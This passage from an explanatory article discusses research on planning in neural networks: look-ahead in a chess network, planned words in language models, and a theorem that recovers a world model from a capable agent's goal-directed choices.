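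The researchers also found a component that carries this information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. The network contains about 1.5 million such numbers. A simple probe could also read White's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

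These findings show look-ahead along the best line of play, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines. They also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely. Black captures on the square of White's first move in 83% of these puzzles, and the effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

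*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same methods to puzzles that the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. A network may therefore contain a working look-ahead mechanism and still play a move that conflicts with its output.

A network of fixed depth can thus look several moves ahead, but its number of layers limits how many reasoning steps it can perform in sequence. This may be one reason Leela's accuracy falls as forced mates get longer.

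### Planned words in language models

A language model writing rhyming verse has to end a line with a word that fits both the rhyme and the sentence. It could choose that word early and write towards it, or continue word by word and find a rhyme only at the end of the line. Researchers call the first option *latent planning* if the plan exists only in the model's internal activations.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that a probe alone cannot show that a model plans, because information about a later word may be present without having any effect. For planning, the paper also requires that an internal representation of the later word cause the model to produce that word. One test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word is "a" or "an". To write "an", the model must already represent "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models of different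 sizes, only those with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently on this test.

The paper also distinguishes between representations that lead the model to write the planned word and representations that shape the words before it. Both kinds became stronger in larger models, but the second kind developed more slowly as model size increased. A small model may therefore represent a planned word without adjusting the earlier words to lead up to it.

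Earlier work on rhyming couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku found evidence of a plan at the line break, before the model writes the second line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines more generally where such information is located and whether it moves while the model writes. It distinguishes places where a probe can read the planned word from places where changing the activations changes the text. Bush and colleagues made the same distinction in earlier work on Sokoban.

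A model that chooses a word and steers towards it meets two of the three requirements for planning, because it forms a plan and acts on it. The rhyming and "a/an" tests offer much less evidence for the third, that the model evaluates alternatives by predicting their consequences. These tests also cover only a single evaluation of the model or a few words, while language models do much of their planning in the text they write.

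### Recovering a forward model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if a policy can reach enough different goals, one can recover a forward model of the environment from its goals and choices, without looking inside the agent. Their method is the reverse of planning, which produces a policy from a forward model and a goal.

Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals that the agent has to reach in order, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent counts as capable if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 72% of the time if the best possible chance is 80%.

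To see how a policy reveals a probability, return to the shove that puts the cup on the mark half the time. Suppose the agent has to shove the cup 100 times, returning it to the start each time. It wins in either of two ways:

- It presses button A first, and at most k of the shoves succeed.
- It presses button B first, and more than k of the shoves succeed.

If k is 20, a capable agent presses B, because more than 20 successes are almost certain. If k is 80, it presses A. When an observer raises k one step at a time, the best possible agent switches from B to A at 50, so the observer concludes that a shove succeeds about half the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, but a large mistake would make it lose too often. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a complete forward model.

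If P is the true probability of an outcome and P̂ the recovered one, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the shove, with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, and at most 0.024 if it can handle goals with 1,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001 and 101 sub-goals, the bound allows an error almost five times as large as the probability. An agent can therefore be capable in this sense without having learned about rare events.

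The proof assumes a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, a fully visible environment and a policy without randomness. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Sokoban violates this last assumption because some pushes cannot be undone.

The main theorem also requires several sub-goals. For n = 1, its formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent aiming only for the best immediate outcome need not contain any information about the probabilities. An inverse policy such as GC-IDM takes one goal state at a time, so the theorem does not apply to it, even though its goals lie many steps away.

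In an experiment, the researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about δ. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to policies with randomness and to partly hidden environments, and shows that goals with only two sub-goals can be enough. But if all states look the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, and then the policy can't reveal them. *World Models in Pieces* accounts for real agents being good at some tasks and bad at others. It groups goals by the single transition they depend on,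 so good performance on one group is evidence only about that part of the forward model.

### Containing a model and searching with it

Richens and colleagues conclude that no model-free route leads to general agents. Their theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals, so it doesn't conflict with AIQI, which is nearly optimal without an environment model but maximises a single reward. The theorem also allows a general agent's model of its environment to be implicit, so the agent doesn't need a separate forward model.

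The theorem does not establish that the agent uses the model for planning, a limit the researchers stress. An agent could act from an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and every goal. An observer could recover an accurate forward model from the table by looking up its actions for many either-or goals. But the agent only looks up one entry at a time, without predicting a next state or comparing two futures. Any planning took place when somebody filled in the table.

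An agent may also have an accurate forward model but plan badly with it, so its choices show only part of what it has learned. To find out whether a network uses a model when it acts, researchers have to change its internal numbers and see whether its behaviour changes to match, as they did with networks that play Sokoban and chess.

The recovered model can still be useful to others. For instance, a designer could use it in a search program to keep the arm away from a vase.
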